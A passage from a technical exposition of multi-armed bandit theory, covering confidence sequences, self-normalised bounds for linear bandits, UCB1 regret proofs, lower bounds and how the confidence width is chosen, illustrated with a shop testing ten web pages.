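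By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 1/δ, the expected capital is still at most 1, and the bound follows from Markov's inequality. With δ = 0.05, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20.

The argument also works without the imaginary lists. The capital attached to this arm changes only in rounds when the learner plays it. The learner chooses the arm before seeing the reward, so the expected factor multiplying the capital is still at most 1.

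With a single λ, Ville's inequality bounds Sₛ by a straight line in s. With probability at least 1 − δ, Sₛ < ln(1/δ)/λ + λσ²s/2 for all s. We can choose λ to minimize the line's height at one sample size, and the width there then equals the fixed-sample width. For a target of 100 plays in the running example, the width at s plays is 0.061·(1 + 100/s). It is 0.122 at 100 plays, as before, but the bound now holds at every other sample size too. At those other sizes, the bound is wider than the fixed-sample bound. The width is 0.67 at ten plays, and it never drops below 0.061 however much data the shop collects.

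*The concentration game* (Balsubramani, 2026) describes the difference between a confidence sequence and an interval read once at a known horizon in similar terms. Knowing the horizon fixes the scale, which λ sets here, and removes the need for the slack that a time-uniform guarantee keeps for times when nobody checks the bound.

To get a width that keeps shrinking, the gambler can split the initial capital over many values of λ. The total is again a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1. Suppose the split follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(ρσ²), where ρ > 0 is a parameter to choose. Completing the square in the exponent gives the total capital

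√(ρ/(s + ρ)) · exp(Sₛ²/(2σ²(s + ρ))).

By Ville's inequality, this stays below 1/δ forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for Sₛ and dividing by s gives the normal-mixture bound:

|μ̂ₛ − μ| < (σ/s)·√((s + ρ) · ln((s + ρ)/(ρδ²))) for every s ≥ 1.

The bound covers both sides at once because the mixture includes both negative and positive values of λ. With ρ = 1, the width at 100 plays is 0.164. The fixed-sample width for both sides was 0.136, so making the bound hold at all sample sizes simultaneously widens it by about a fifth.

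The table compares the widths for σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, for a single arm.

| Method | Guarantee | 10 plays | 100 plays | 1,000 plays | 10,000 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sample bound | one side, one size | 0.387 | 0.122 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| Union over 10,000 sizes | one side, sizes up to 10,000 | 0.781 | 0.247 | 0.078 | 0.025 |
| Shares δ/(s(s + 1)) | one side, all sizes | 0.620 | 0.247 | 0.092 | 0.033 |
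| Peeling as in Howard and colleagues | one side, all sizes | 0.566 | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Normal mixture, ρ = 1 | both sides, all sizes | 0.480 | 0.164 | 0.057 | 0.019 |

The normal mixture bound has ln s inside the square root where the peeling bound has ln ln s, so the peeling bound must eventually become tighter. For two-sided bounds at this δ, that happens only after about 300,000 plays. Howard and colleagues recommend mixtures for most applications because experiments seldom run for more than a hundred times their earliest possible stopping time.

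The choice of ρ determines where the bound is tightest. At δ = 0.05, the best ρ for a planned sample size is about an eighth of that size, so ρ = 1 suits about eight plays. Raising ρ to 12 reduces the width at 100 plays to 0.152. Underestimating the sample size does little harm, because the width relative to 1/√s grows by only about a fifth between the planned size and a hundred times that size.

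### How narrow the width can get

The law of the iterated logarithm sets the limit for an arm that the learner plays forever. For independent rewards with standard deviation σ, the ratio

Sₛ / (σ√(2s ln ln s))

has a largest limiting value of exactly 1, with probability 1. If the width is eventually smaller than σ√(2 ln ln s/s) by some constant factor, it will fail infinitely often. This is why the fixed-sample width, a constant divided by √s, cannot hold at all sample sizes. Peeling attains the best possible rate, and by choosing the blocks and their shares suitably, Howard and colleagues can bring the leading constant as close to the limit as they like. The price is a larger term added to ln ln s, which widens the bound at small sample sizes.

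The law is of little use for experiments of realistic length. At 10,000 plays its limit is 0.0105, which is below even the fixed-sample width of 0.0122. For δ = 0.05, the limit does not reach the fixed-sample width until e²⁰ plays, or about 485 million. A second result of Howard and colleagues is more relevant in practice. For any exact mixture bound, some sub-Gaussian processes cross it with probability arbitrarily close to δ. Without further assumptions, narrowing such a bound at some sample sizes therefore requires widening it at others.

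Recent work adds assumptions or gives up part of the guarantee. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduced confidence sequences that rely, like most confidence intervals, on a large-sample approximation. These extend time-uniform inference to problems such as estimating treatment effects from observational data, where exact finite-sample bounds are typically impossible. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, also require the intervals to hold only from a starting sample size m up to a fixed multiple of m, rather than forever. If the multiple is 1, this gives the textbook interval from the central limit theorem, and as the multiple grows without limit, the guarantee becomes that of an asymptotic confidence sequence. Between these extremes, the width can shrink like 1/√s over the whole window, without a growing logarithmic factor.

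Such intervals suit an A/B test with a known maximum size. They are riskier for a UCB rule, because the approximation requires a large m, and a bandit algorithm makes its most serious mistakes about arms it has played only a few times.

### Arms that share features

With ten pages, the learner can give each page its own width and apply a union bound over the ten. For the normal mixture with ρ = 1, this raises the width at 100 plays from 0.164 to 0.196. But suppose the shop builds its pages from ten design elements, each either present or absent. That makes 1,024 possible pages, so 10,000 visitors average about ten per page. Each page's width would then be about 0.78, which is too wide to be useful for a click rate.

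If each element raises or lowers the click rate by a fixed amount, every visitor carries information about all the pages. In a linear bandit, each arm has a known vector x of d features, and its true mean is xᵀθ for an unknown vector θ of d coefficients that all arms share. For the shop, d = 11: a constant, plus one feature per element that is +1 if the element is present and −1 if it is absent. The learner estimates θ by regularised least squares. The estimate θ̂ depends on the matrix

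V = λI + Σ xxᵀ,

where the sum runs over all plays so far and λ > 0 (a regularisation constant here, unrelated to the λ above) pulls the coefficients slightly towards zero. V records how much data the learner has in each direction of the feature space.

The dependence between data and choices is harder to handle here. For a fixed arm x, the error of the estimated mean is xᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ. Each past noise term enters this error with a weight that depends on the inverse of V, and therefore on the arms the learner played later. Those later choices depended on the noise, so the earlier arguments do not apply to this error. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) report in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* that several earlier papers overlooked this and contained mistaken proofs.

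Their solution is the mixture argument in d dimensions. Let S be the sum of each play's noise times its feature vector. For a fixed vector u, the process

exp(uᵀS − (σ²/2)·Σ(uᵀx)²)

is a non-negative supermartingale, because the learner picks each x before it sees the noise. Averaging over u with a d-dimensional normal distribution and applying Ville's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round

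SᵀV⁻¹S ≤ σ²·(ln(det V/λᵈ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

This bound is called self-normalised because the matrix V that scales the sum comes from the same data as the sum. With a single feature that always equals 1, it reduces to the normal-mixture bound with ρ = λ.

If the length of θ is at most B, it follows that θ lies within an ellipsoid around the estimate:

√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ)) ≤ β, with β = σ√(ln(det V/λᵈ) + 2 ln(1/δ)) + B√λ.

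The last term allows for the pull towards zero. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the learner has much data and wide where it has little. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it gives each arm the width

β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

If the ellipsoid contains θ, the bounds for all arms hold at once, including arms the learner has never played. The ellipsoid can therefore replace a union bound over arms. The formula then depends on the number of features, d, instead of the number of arms, since ln(det V/λᵈ) grows like d ln t after t rounds.

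Suppose the shop with 1,024 pages spreads its 10,000 visitors evenly over the pages, with λ = 1 and B = 1. The ellipsoid then gives every page a width of about 0.205, compared with 0.78 for separate estimates. For ten unrelated pages, each treated as its own feature and played 100 times, the ellipsoid is wider. It gives about 0.36, even without the term B√λ, while separate mixtures give 0.196. An ellipsoid bounds the error in all directions at once, which is worthwhile only when there are many more arms than features.

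Adaptive choice also widens the bounds in the example. If the shop had fixed in advance which pages to show, each error would be a weighted sum of independent noise terms, and a union bound over the 1,024 pages would give a width of about 0.076. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that bounds for one fixed x under a fixed plan don't contain the factor √d that comes with the ellipsoid. They also show that an adaptive plan can make this factor unavoidable, because a learner can choose plays that push the estimate for one particular x away from the truth. When they wrote, it was an open question how to build widths that adjust to the actual amount of dependence in the data.

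Earlier confidence ellipsoids were larger. One bound that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compare with theirs held only for a fixed round, so covering all rounds required another union bound, with a failure probability of δ/t² for round t. Removing such union bounds and replacing worst-case quantities with observed ones such as det V improved the regret bound by a logarithmic factor. They report a larger gain in experiments, an order-of-magnitude improvement over an earlier algorithm. They also applied the mixture bound to unrelated arms, where, with probability 1 − δ, the regret of a UCB rule with a fixed δ stops growing with the horizon.

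The self-normalised bound is still a standard tool. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses it with essentially the same proof. All of these widths assume that the mean reward is linear in the features. If two design elements work well only together, the ellipsoid can exclude the truth however many visitors the shop has. Click probabilities also have to stay between 0 and 1, which a logistic model ensures but a linear one doesn't. In *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales*, Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub (2025) constructed confidence ellipsoids for logistic models that remain valid at all times under adaptive choice. Their bound scales with the conditional variance of the noise instead of a fixed σ. It depends on how much information the observed features carry, with no explicit dimension, so it applies even to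 arms with infinitely many features.

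## How an upper confidence bound limits the plays of a worse arm

For unrelated arms, a plain union over sample sizes is enough to prove that a learner plays each worse arm only a logarithmic number of times. Auer and colleagues gave the standard proof for UCB1, a rule for rewards between 0 and 1. UCB1 first plays every arm once. After t rounds it gives each arm the score

μ̂ᵢ + √(2 ln t / s),

where s is the number of times it has played that arm so far, and it plays the arm with the highest score next.

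Each play of an arm shrinks its margin, while the other arms' margins grow slightly because t has increased. A page with 100 plays has a margin of 0.372 after 1,000 rounds. If the learner then does not play it until round 10,000, the margin rises to 0.429. A neglected arm is therefore always played again eventually, which the greedy rule does not guarantee.

The margin is the same confidence width that Sharon and Zhang use for network links. For a fixed s, the probability of an underestimate that large is at most t⁻⁴, and the same bound holds for an overestimate.

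### Three ways to choose a worse arm

Suppose that after t rounds the best arm has s plays and a worse arm i has sᵢ plays. Write w and wᵢ for their widths. The learner picks arm i next only if μ̂ᵢ + wᵢ ≥ μ̂₁ + w, and this requires at least one of the following:

- The best arm's average is too low by at least its width: μ̂₁ ≤ μ₁ − w.
- Arm i's average is too high by at least its width: μ̂ᵢ ≥ μᵢ + wᵢ.
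- Arm i's width still exceeds half the gap: 2wᵢ > Δᵢ.

If none of these holds, then

μ̂₁ + w > μ₁ = μᵢ + Δᵢ ≥ μᵢ + 2wᵢ > μ̂ᵢ + wᵢ,

so the best arm has the higher score and the learner does not pick arm i.

For given values of s and sᵢ, a large underestimate of the best arm has probability at most t⁻⁴, and so does a large overestimate of arm i. Whether the width exceeds half the gap depends only on t and sᵢ. It does when 2√(2 ln t/sᵢ) > Δᵢ, or equivalently when sᵢ < 8 ln t/Δᵢ². Since t never exceeds the horizon n, this is impossible once arm i has been played at least 8 ln n/Δᵢ² times.

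The argument holds no matter how often the learner has played the best arm. After a few plays, the arm's average may be far from μ₁, but its width is also large, so its score stays above μ₁ unless the average is too low by more than the width.

### Adding up the failures

Let ℓ be 8 ln n/Δᵢ², rounded up. The first ℓ plays of arm i add at most ℓ to the bound. After that, the algorithm plays arm i only if it greatly underestimates the best arm or greatly overestimates arm i, so the rest of the proof bounds the expected number of rounds in which either error occurs.

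Because s and sᵢ depend on earlier rewards, Auer and colleagues take a union over every pair of values possible after t rounds. There are at most t² such pairs, and each contributes a probability of at most 2t⁻⁴, for a total of at most 2t⁻². Summing over all rounds gives

2 · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 2 · π²/6 = π²/3.

Rounding up to ℓ adds at most 1, and the result is

E[Nᵢ(n)] ≤ 8 ln n/Δᵢ² + 1 + π²/3.

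The expected regret is at most 8 ln n · Σ 1/Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δᵢ, where both sums run over the worse arms. This follows from multiplying the bound on each worse arm's expected number of plays by that arm's gap Δᵢ and adding the results.

The constant π²/3 is larger than necessary. The union bound over pairs counts each failure of the best arm up to t times, once for every value of sᵢ. Two separate union bounds, one over s and one over sᵢ, would give 2t⁻³ per round instead of 2t⁻². The sum also includes t = 1, which alone contributes 2, although arm i cannot have had ℓ plays by then. In the running example with 10,000 visitors, ℓ is 7,369, and the terms from t = 7,369 onwards total less than 0.0003. Almost all of the bound comes from plays made while the width is still too large to separate the two arms.

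Auer and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't require rewards to be independent across arms. Rewards from the same arm can also depend on each other, as long as the expected next reward is μᵢ whatever the arm's earlier rewards were.

### The bound for ten pages

With a gap of 0.1, the bound on the plays of each worse page is 800 ln n + 4.3. The table compares this bound with an equal split of the visitors. The last column roughly estimates the plays UCB1 actually makes, assuming that every page's average equals its true mean. Under this assumption, UCB1 keeps the scores of all pages nearly equal, which determines how often it plays each one.

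| Visitors | Bound on plays per worse page | Bound on regret | Regret of an equal split | Estimated plays per worse page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,370 | 6,635 | 900 | 660 |
| 100,000 | 9,210 | 8,293 | 9,000 | 1,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,060 | 9,951 | 90,000 | 2,490 |

With 10,000 visitors the bound is almost useless, because it allows the nine inferior pages 7,370 plays each, over 66,000 in total. Even a shop that shows every visitor an inferior page has a regret of only 1,000. With 100,000 visitors the bound is slightly below the regret of an equal split, and it guarantees a much lower regret only in longer experiments.

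UCB1 does much better than its proven bound. The proof allows for a worse arm whose average is too high by a full width, so the width has to shrink to half the gap. If the average is accurate, a width equal to the gap is enough, and the learner reaches it after a quarter as many plays. The best arm's average also has a width added to it, which raises the bound that a worse arm must exceed to be played. This matters most over short horizons, when the best arm has also had few plays. According to *Bandit theory, part I*, a set of lecture notes, refinements can reduce the constant 8 to 1/2, the lowest possible value.

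The regret bound for a single arm, about 8 ln n/Δᵢ, grows without limit as the gap Δᵢ shrinks. But an arm with a tiny gap adds little regret, however often the learner plays it. Chen and colleagues therefore split the arms at a threshold. Together, the arms with gaps below the threshold add at most the threshold times n to the regret, and the logarithmic bound limits the regret from the other arms. A threshold of order √(K ln n/n) limits the total regret to order √(Kn ln n) for every set of gaps. Explore-then-commit with a fixed number of trial plays achieves only order K^(1/3)·n^(2/3), and no rule can do better than order √(Kn) in the worst case.

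### A fixed budget of plays

*Bandit theory, part I* gives a shorter proof for a learner that knows the horizon n and uses ln n instead of ln t in every round. There are Kn combinations of arm and sample size from 1 to n. For each combination, the arm's average falls outside its width of the true mean with probability at most 2n⁻⁴. By the union bound, all the averages stay within their widths with probability at least 1 − 2K/n³. For ten pages and 10,000 visitors, the chance of any failure is at most 2 in 100 billion.

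In runs where all the confidence bounds hold, the rest of the argument involves no probability. The best arm's score never drops below μ₁. A worse arm's score is at most μᵢ + 2wᵢ, which is no higher than μ₁ once the arm has had 8 ln n/Δᵢ² plays, so the learner plays it no more than that many times. In the remaining runs, the learner plays arm i at most n times, so these runs add at most 2K/n² to the expected number of plays. The lecture notes use a looser failure probability of 2/n and get a bound of 8 ln n/Δᵢ² + 2.

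The budget limits the number of wrong choices in nearly every run, not just on average, so it can rule out misidentification if the horizon is long enough. In the running example, the nine budgets add up to about 7,200 ln n plays, which is less than half of the horizon once n exceeds roughly 174,000. For horizons that long, the probability that the learner spends most of a run on worse pages is at most 20/n³. For shorter horizons, the budgets are too large to rule out such a run.

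Chen and colleagues combine the two proofs for normal rewards with standard deviation 1. They use the width √(2 ln(n²/δ)/s) and conclude that a worse arm is played at most 8 ln(n²/δ)/Δᵢ² + 2 times in expectation. However, they apply the tail bound at the arm's current number of plays as if that number were fixed in advance. A union bound over the n possible sample sizes fixes this and raises the constant term from 2 to at most 3.

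### The chance of a wrong choice in one round

Both proofs limit how many times the learner plays a worse arm, but neither limits the chance that it chooses wrongly in a particular round. After 10,000 rounds in the running example, the three-event argument gives a probability of at most 2 in 100 million that the learner next plays a given page that has used up its budget. It gives no limit for a page still within its budget, and almost all the pages are still within budget at that point.

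A better proof could not fill this gap, because for some rewards UCB1 is certain to keep making wrong choices. If two arms give rewards of exactly 0.55 and 0.45 every time, which the theorem allows, the learner's choices involve no randomness, so the chance of a wrong choice in any round is either 0 or 1. An arm's margin keeps growing while it isn't played, so UCB1 returns to the worse arm infinitely often, and the chance is 1 in each of those rounds. This happens in about 880 of the first 10,000 rounds.

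The per-round bound of Auer and colleagues applies to a different rule, a version of ε-greedy with decreasing exploration. In round t it plays a random arm with probability

εₜ = min(1, cK/(d²t)),

and otherwise the arm with the highest average. Here c is a positive constant, and d must be positive and no larger than the gap between the best arm and the second best. The chance of playing a given worse arm in round n is then at most c/(d²n) plus terms that vanish faster, if c is large enough.

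The term c/(d²n) is the chance of picking that arm at random, εₙ/K. The learner can also play arm i because its average is at least as high as the best arm's. This requires one of the two averages to be off by at least Δᵢ/2 in the wrong direction. For each average, the probability of such an error after s plays is at most exp(−sΔᵢ²/2). The random plays ensure that s is large, because they come at a rate fixed in advance. By round n, the expected number of random plays of each arm is proportional to (c/d²)·ln n. Bernstein's inequality, a tail bound that uses the variance, shows that the actual number is rarely less than half of this. The chance of a misleading average therefore falls like a power of n, and this power is greater than 1 if c is large enough.

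With d = 0.1 and c = 10, the rule chooses among the ten pages purely at random for the first 10,000 rounds, so a shop with 10,000 visitors has the same expected regret as with an equal split. In round 1,000,000, the leading term is 0.1% for each worse page, or 0.9% for all nine together. If the shop sets d above the true gap, the theorem no longer applies, because the rule may explore too little. Halving d quadruples the exploration. UCB1 needs no such setting because it adjusts how often it plays each worse arm to that arm's gap.

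Auer and colleagues tested ε-greedy in simulations of 100,000 plays, averaged over 100 runs. They set d to the true gap and searched for a good c separately for each problem. With these settings, ε-greedy was almost always the best of the rules they compared. The ten averages of the running example were one of two significant exceptions. Auer and colleagues attribute both to the fact that ε-greedy explores all arms equally, which loses reward when many of them are worse. With a poorly chosen c, performance usually deteriorated quickly.

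### One theorem for many algorithms

The budget argument depends very little on how the learner estimates the means. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, states it as a general theorem with a single condition. For each arm, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate must lie within

r(m) = √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/m) + c₁ ln(1/δ)/m

of the true mean at all sample sizes m up to the horizon at once. The constants σ and c₁ come from the tail bound, and the second term allows for bounds that use the variance. Let the learner always play the arm with the largest estimate plus r(m), with δ = 1/(Kn). The theorem then bounds the expected plays of a worse arm by m₀ + 1, where m₀ is the larger of 128σ² ln(Kn)/Δ² and 8c₁ ln(Kn)/Δ, rounded up. The regret is therefore logarithmic in n.

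Krishnamurthy applies the theorem to UCB and to UCB-V, which replaces the fixed σ with an estimate of each arm's variance. The theorem also covers linear bandits if there are finitely many arms and repeated plays of an arm shrink its width at the usual rate. It covers finite-arm versions of GP-UCB, which models the mean rewards as a smooth function of the arms' features. It also covers rules that add random noise to the scores if the noise is small compared with the gaps in every round. That condition excludes Thompson sampling, which draws each arm's score from a probability distribution over its mean and needs further arguments. The theorem does not cover rewards chosen by an adversary, problems where the gaps change with each visitor's features, or GP-UCB with a continuum of arms. Krishnamurthy also lists gap-free regret bounds as out of scope, although the threshold argument gives one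 from the same kind of count.

The theorem assumes that its condition holds, and proving that is the difficult part. For ordinary UCB, Krishnamurthy states that Hoeffding's inequality gives the condition with σ² = 1/4, but the inequality covers only one sample size at a time. A union bound over sample sizes establishes the condition with σ² = 1 and c₁ = 0. With these values, m₀ is about 147,000 for the ten pages and 10,000 visitors, or twenty times the bound for UCB1. The theorem is useful for showing how regret grows, but not for planning an experiment.

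One step in the published proof also fails, though the theorem is still true. Krishnamurthy argues that a play of arm i beyond m₀ would require an error of at least Δᵢ/4, either in arm i's average or, at some sample size, in the best arm's average. Krishnamurthy also claims that neither error can occur when all intervals hold, but the best arm's average can be that far off while its interval holds. For example, after one visitor the best page's average is either 0 or 1, which is at least 0.45 away from its true click rate. The three-event argument avoids this problem because it compares μ₁ with the best arm's score, which includes the width, rather than with its average.

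### Machine-checked proofs

Gaps like these are a reason to have a computer check the proof. *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL* (Faber, 2025) describes a project to verify the algorithm's probabilistic guarantees and regret bounds in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the assumptions and earlier results. The project follows a set of Oxford lecture notes rather than the 2002 paper. The proof text, *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL* (Faber, 2026), proves less than that description suggests.

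Isabelle has checked three main parts of the proof. The first is the identity that regret equals the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap times its number of plays. The second is Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed number of independent, bounded rewards. The third is a version of the three-event argument, in which the learner picks a worse arm only if the best arm's upper bound is no higher than μ₁ or the worse arm's upper bound is at least μ₁.

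The final regret theorem assumes without proof the two statements that would connect these ingredients. One bounds the expected plays of an arm by its budget plus the expected number of plays beyond it. The other limits the chance of a play beyond the budget to 2δ per round, and proving it would require dealing with data-dependent sample sizes. The theorem also requires one fixed δ to equal 1/t^ε, for a constant ε > 0, in every round t it covers, which is impossible for more than one round. Finally, it requires every arm to have a positive gap, but the best arm has a gap of 0. The theorem is formally correct, but no bandit problem satisfies its assumptions. Faber has verified parts of the UCB proof, but not the regret bound.

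In a separate project, *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, Degenne and Rauber do list a complete regret bound for UCB among their results. They use another proof assistant, Lean, and also cover explore-then-commit. They prove that a probability space for the interaction between learner and arms exists, and they include the concentration inequalities. An early outline of the project, *LeanBandits* (Degenne, 2025), handles data-dependent sample sizes by defining the m-th reward of every arm. If the learner never plays an arm m times, that reward is an independent draw from the arm's distribution. This makes precise the imaginary list of rewards written before the experiment begins.

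## Choosing the width: exploration cost against the chance of missing the best arm

The UCB1 proof requires a width that the errors in the estimated rewards rarely exceed, but it does not specify how rarely. A larger width makes the learner less likely to abandon the best arm after a few unlucky rewards, but it also makes the learner keep testing worse arms for longer.

### Two outcomes

Lattimore and Szepesvári reduce the choice to a rough calculation with two arms, a gap Δ and normal rewards with standard deviation 1. With probability δ the learner misses the best arm and plays the worse one for most of the n rounds, so its regret is about nΔ. Otherwise it plays the worse arm until the width √(2 ln(1/δ)/s) has shrunk to about the gap. This takes a number of plays of order ln(1/δ)/Δ², and each of them costs Δ. Ignoring constants, the expected regret is therefore about

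nΔδ + (1/Δ)·ln(1/δ).

The sum is smallest at δ = 1/(nΔ²). The table shows both terms for n = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, where missing the best arm adds 1,000 to the regret. The last column shows δ(nΔ)², the amount that runs that miss the best arm add to the second moment of the regret (its expected square).

| Failure probability δ | Exploration cost | Expected cost of missing | Expected regret | Second moment from misses |
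|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23 | 100 | 123 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 = 1/(nΔ²) | 46 | 10 | 56 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 92 | 0.1 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.000001 = 1/(nΔ)² | 138 | 0.001 | 138 | 1 |

Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the expected regret from 56 to 138 but makes misidentifying the best arm 10,000 times rarer. The standard deviation of the regret drops from about 95 to less than 1. Since ln(1/δ) only triples, the width at a given number of plays grows by a factor of √3.

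Lattimore and Szepesvári call the increase in regret slight, because for a fixed gap and a long horizon it approaches a factor of two. At this horizon it is a factor of 2.5, and the learner incurs about 92 more regret in nearly every run to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Someone with a single run might accept that trade, but someone who runs thousands of experiments probably would not. Setting δ too high is harder to justify. With δ = 0.1, the expected regret is nearly as high as with δ at one in a million, and one run in ten goes wrong.

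The δ that minimises expected regret depends on the unknown gap Δ. But after s plays of an arm, the learner can distinguish gaps of about 1/√s, so n/s can replace nΔ². Several widths below use this substitution.

### A fixed failure probability

A learner can also choose δ once and keep it, whatever the horizon. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues analyse such a rule, UCB(δ). It uses a slightly wider version of the normal-mixture width, with failure probability δ/K for each arm, which contains neither n nor the round number t. With probability at least 1 − δ, each worse arm therefore has a budget of plays that never increases. In those runs the regret for σ = 1 is at most

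Σᵢ (3Δᵢ + (16/Δᵢ)·ln(2K/(Δᵢδ))),

where the sum runs over the worse arms. If the shop with ten pages scales the width to σ = 1/2 and sets δ = 0.05, this limit is about 2,740 clicks at any horizon. The bound for UCB1 is already 9,951 at a million visitors and continues to rise.

In the remaining runs, regret can grow in proportion to the horizon. As with the simple margin 1/√s, a neglected page's score never rises, so the shop can abandon the best page for good. If this happened in 5% of runs, it would add 0.005n to the expected regret, or 50,000 clicks over ten million visitors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the rule on ten arms with δ = 0.0001 and averaged ten runs, far too few to show a failure this rare. They note that δ = 1/n makes the expected regret logarithmic again, since the missed runs then add at most a constant.

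### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Regret that stops growing seems to contradict the theorem of Lai and Robbins, which says that regret must grow at least logarithmically. The theorem concerns the expected regret of consistent rules. A rule is consistent on a family of reward distributions if its expected regret grows more slowly than nᵖ for every p > 0, on every problem in the family. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, state the result for families with one parameter. As n goes to infinity, the ratio of expected regret to ln n eventually stays above, or arbitrarily close to,

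Σᵢ Δᵢ/Dᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between arm i's reward distribution and the best arm's. For normal rewards with standard deviation σ, Dᵢ is Δᵢ²/(2σ²), so each worse arm contributes 2σ²/Δᵢ. For pages with click rates of 45% and 55%, D is 0.0201. A consistent rule must therefore show each worse page about 50 ln n times in the long run.

The proof compares two shops. In the first, page i has a click rate of 45% and the best page has 55%. The second shop is identical except that page i has a click rate slightly above 55%, which makes it the best page. Suppose the rule typically shows page i only s times in the first shop. The responses of those s visitors are less probable in the second shop by a factor of about exp(−sD). All other pages behave the same in both shops, so in the second shop the rule also stops showing page i after about s visitors with probability at least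 roughly exp(−sD). When that happens, it loses a number of clicks proportional to n, because page i is the best page there.

For a consistent rule, the probability of such a high-regret run is at most about nᵖ⁻¹. So exp(−sD) ≤ nᵖ⁻¹, which gives s ≥ (1 − p)·ln n/D. Since p can be as small as we like, s must be at least about ln n/D. This step is called a change of measure because it uses the probability of data under one distribution to bound the probability of the same data under another. For example, if the rule typically gave page i only 100 visitors, it would abandon the best page in about 13% of the second shop's runs.

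The same argument applies when δ is fixed. A learner who accepts a probability δ of abandoning the best arm needs about ln(1/δ)/D plays of each worse arm, which does not depend on n. The expected regret of UCB(δ) can then grow like δn, so the algorithm need not be consistent and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem describes a limit and says nothing definite about 10,000 visitors. Lattimore (2018), in *Refining the Confidence Level for Optimistic Bandit Strategies*, gives a version for finite horizons, with normal rewards, σ = 1 and gaps up to 1/2. If a rule's worst-case regret over n rounds is W, then its regret on a particular problem is at least

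Σᵢ max(0, (2 ln(n/W) + 2 ln(εΔᵢ/8)) / ((1 + ε)Δᵢ))

for every ε between 0 and 1. Take two arms with a gap of 0.1 and a rule with W = √(2n). At n = 10,000 the bound is zero. At a million it is about 22, while the asymptotic formula gives 276. A good worst-case guarantee does force logarithmic regret on easier problems, but over moderate horizons the provable minimum is small.

### The constant in front of the logarithm

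For rewards between 0 and 1, UCB1 uses the width √(ρ ln t/s) with ρ = 2. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) proves that for ρ > 1/2 the regret approaches ρ ln n · Σ 1/Δᵢ. Reducing ρ from 2 to just above 1/2 therefore cuts the long-run regret to about a quarter. In the running example, each worse page then gets about 50 ln n plays, which is very close to the Lai–Robbins limit.

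The guarantee no longer holds when ρ is below 1/2. Wang and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Salomon and colleagues that, for some problems, the regret then grows almost as fast as n^(1−2ρ). At ρ = 0, the rule is greedy.

For example, suppose two pages have click rates of 90% and 80%, and ρ = 1/4. If none of the better page's first s visitors click, its score is √(ln t/(4s)). The other page's score settles near 0.8, so the better page isn't shown again until t reaches about e^(2.56s), or 12.9ˢ. Each additional visitor who doesn't click makes such a run 10 times less likely but the wait almost 13 times longer, so the expected loss from these runs grows without limit, roughly like n^0.1. With ρ = 1/2, each additional failure to click makes the wait only 3.6 times longer, and the expected loss from these runs stays bounded.

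Auer and colleagues used a width in the dangerous range in UCB1-Tuned, a variant of UCB1 that replaces the factor of 2 with the smaller of 1/4 and an upper bound on the arm's variance. It did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. The example suggests that no logarithmic bound holds, because after a string of failures the variance bound is large and the factor is exactly 1/4. Their experiments included the example's pair of success rates but were unlikely to reveal the problem, because they averaged only 100 runs of 100,000 plays and the better arm fails on its first four plays in one run in 10,000. After four such failures, the algorithm does not play that arm again until about play 28,000.

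They had used the same pair of arms to tune the ε-greedy rule and UCB2. In ε-greedy, the parameter c sets the amount of random exploration. UCB2 plays the chosen arm for a block of rounds, and the block lengths grow by a factor of 1 + α. Regret grew linearly when either parameter was too small, and logarithmically but with a large constant when it was too large. For c, this is the same trade-off as in the two-outcome calculation.

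UCB2 was easier to tune than ε-greedy. Its performance varied little with α as long as α was fairly small, and Auer and colleagues used α = 0.001 in all later experiments.

### What goes inside the logarithm

The widths in the next table differ mainly in the quantity inside the logarithm. The formulas are for σ = 1, where UCB1's width becomes √(8 ln t/s). At other noise levels, each width is σ times the formula. The numerical widths are for the ten pages with σ = 1/2, in the last of 10,000 rounds, assuming no other page has had fewer plays. The last two columns omit terms that matter less over long horizons, and the worst-case column also omits constants.

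| Rule | Width for σ = 1 | 100 plays | 1,000 plays | Long-run regret per worse arm | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | √(8 ln t/s) | 0.429 | 0.136 | 8 ln n/Δ | √(Kn ln n) |
| Asymptotically optimal UCB | √(2 ln(1 + t ln² t)/s) | 0.261 | 0.083 | 2 ln n/Δ | √(Kn ln n) |
| Lai's index | √(2 ln(n/s)/s) | 0.152 | 0.034 | 2 ln n/Δ | √(Kn ln K) |
| MOSS | √(4 ln(n/(Ks))/s) | 0.152 | 0 | at most 4 ln n/Δ | √(Kn) |
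| AdaUCB | √(2 ln(n/H)/s) | 0.123 | 0.027 | 2 ln n/Δ | √(Kn) |

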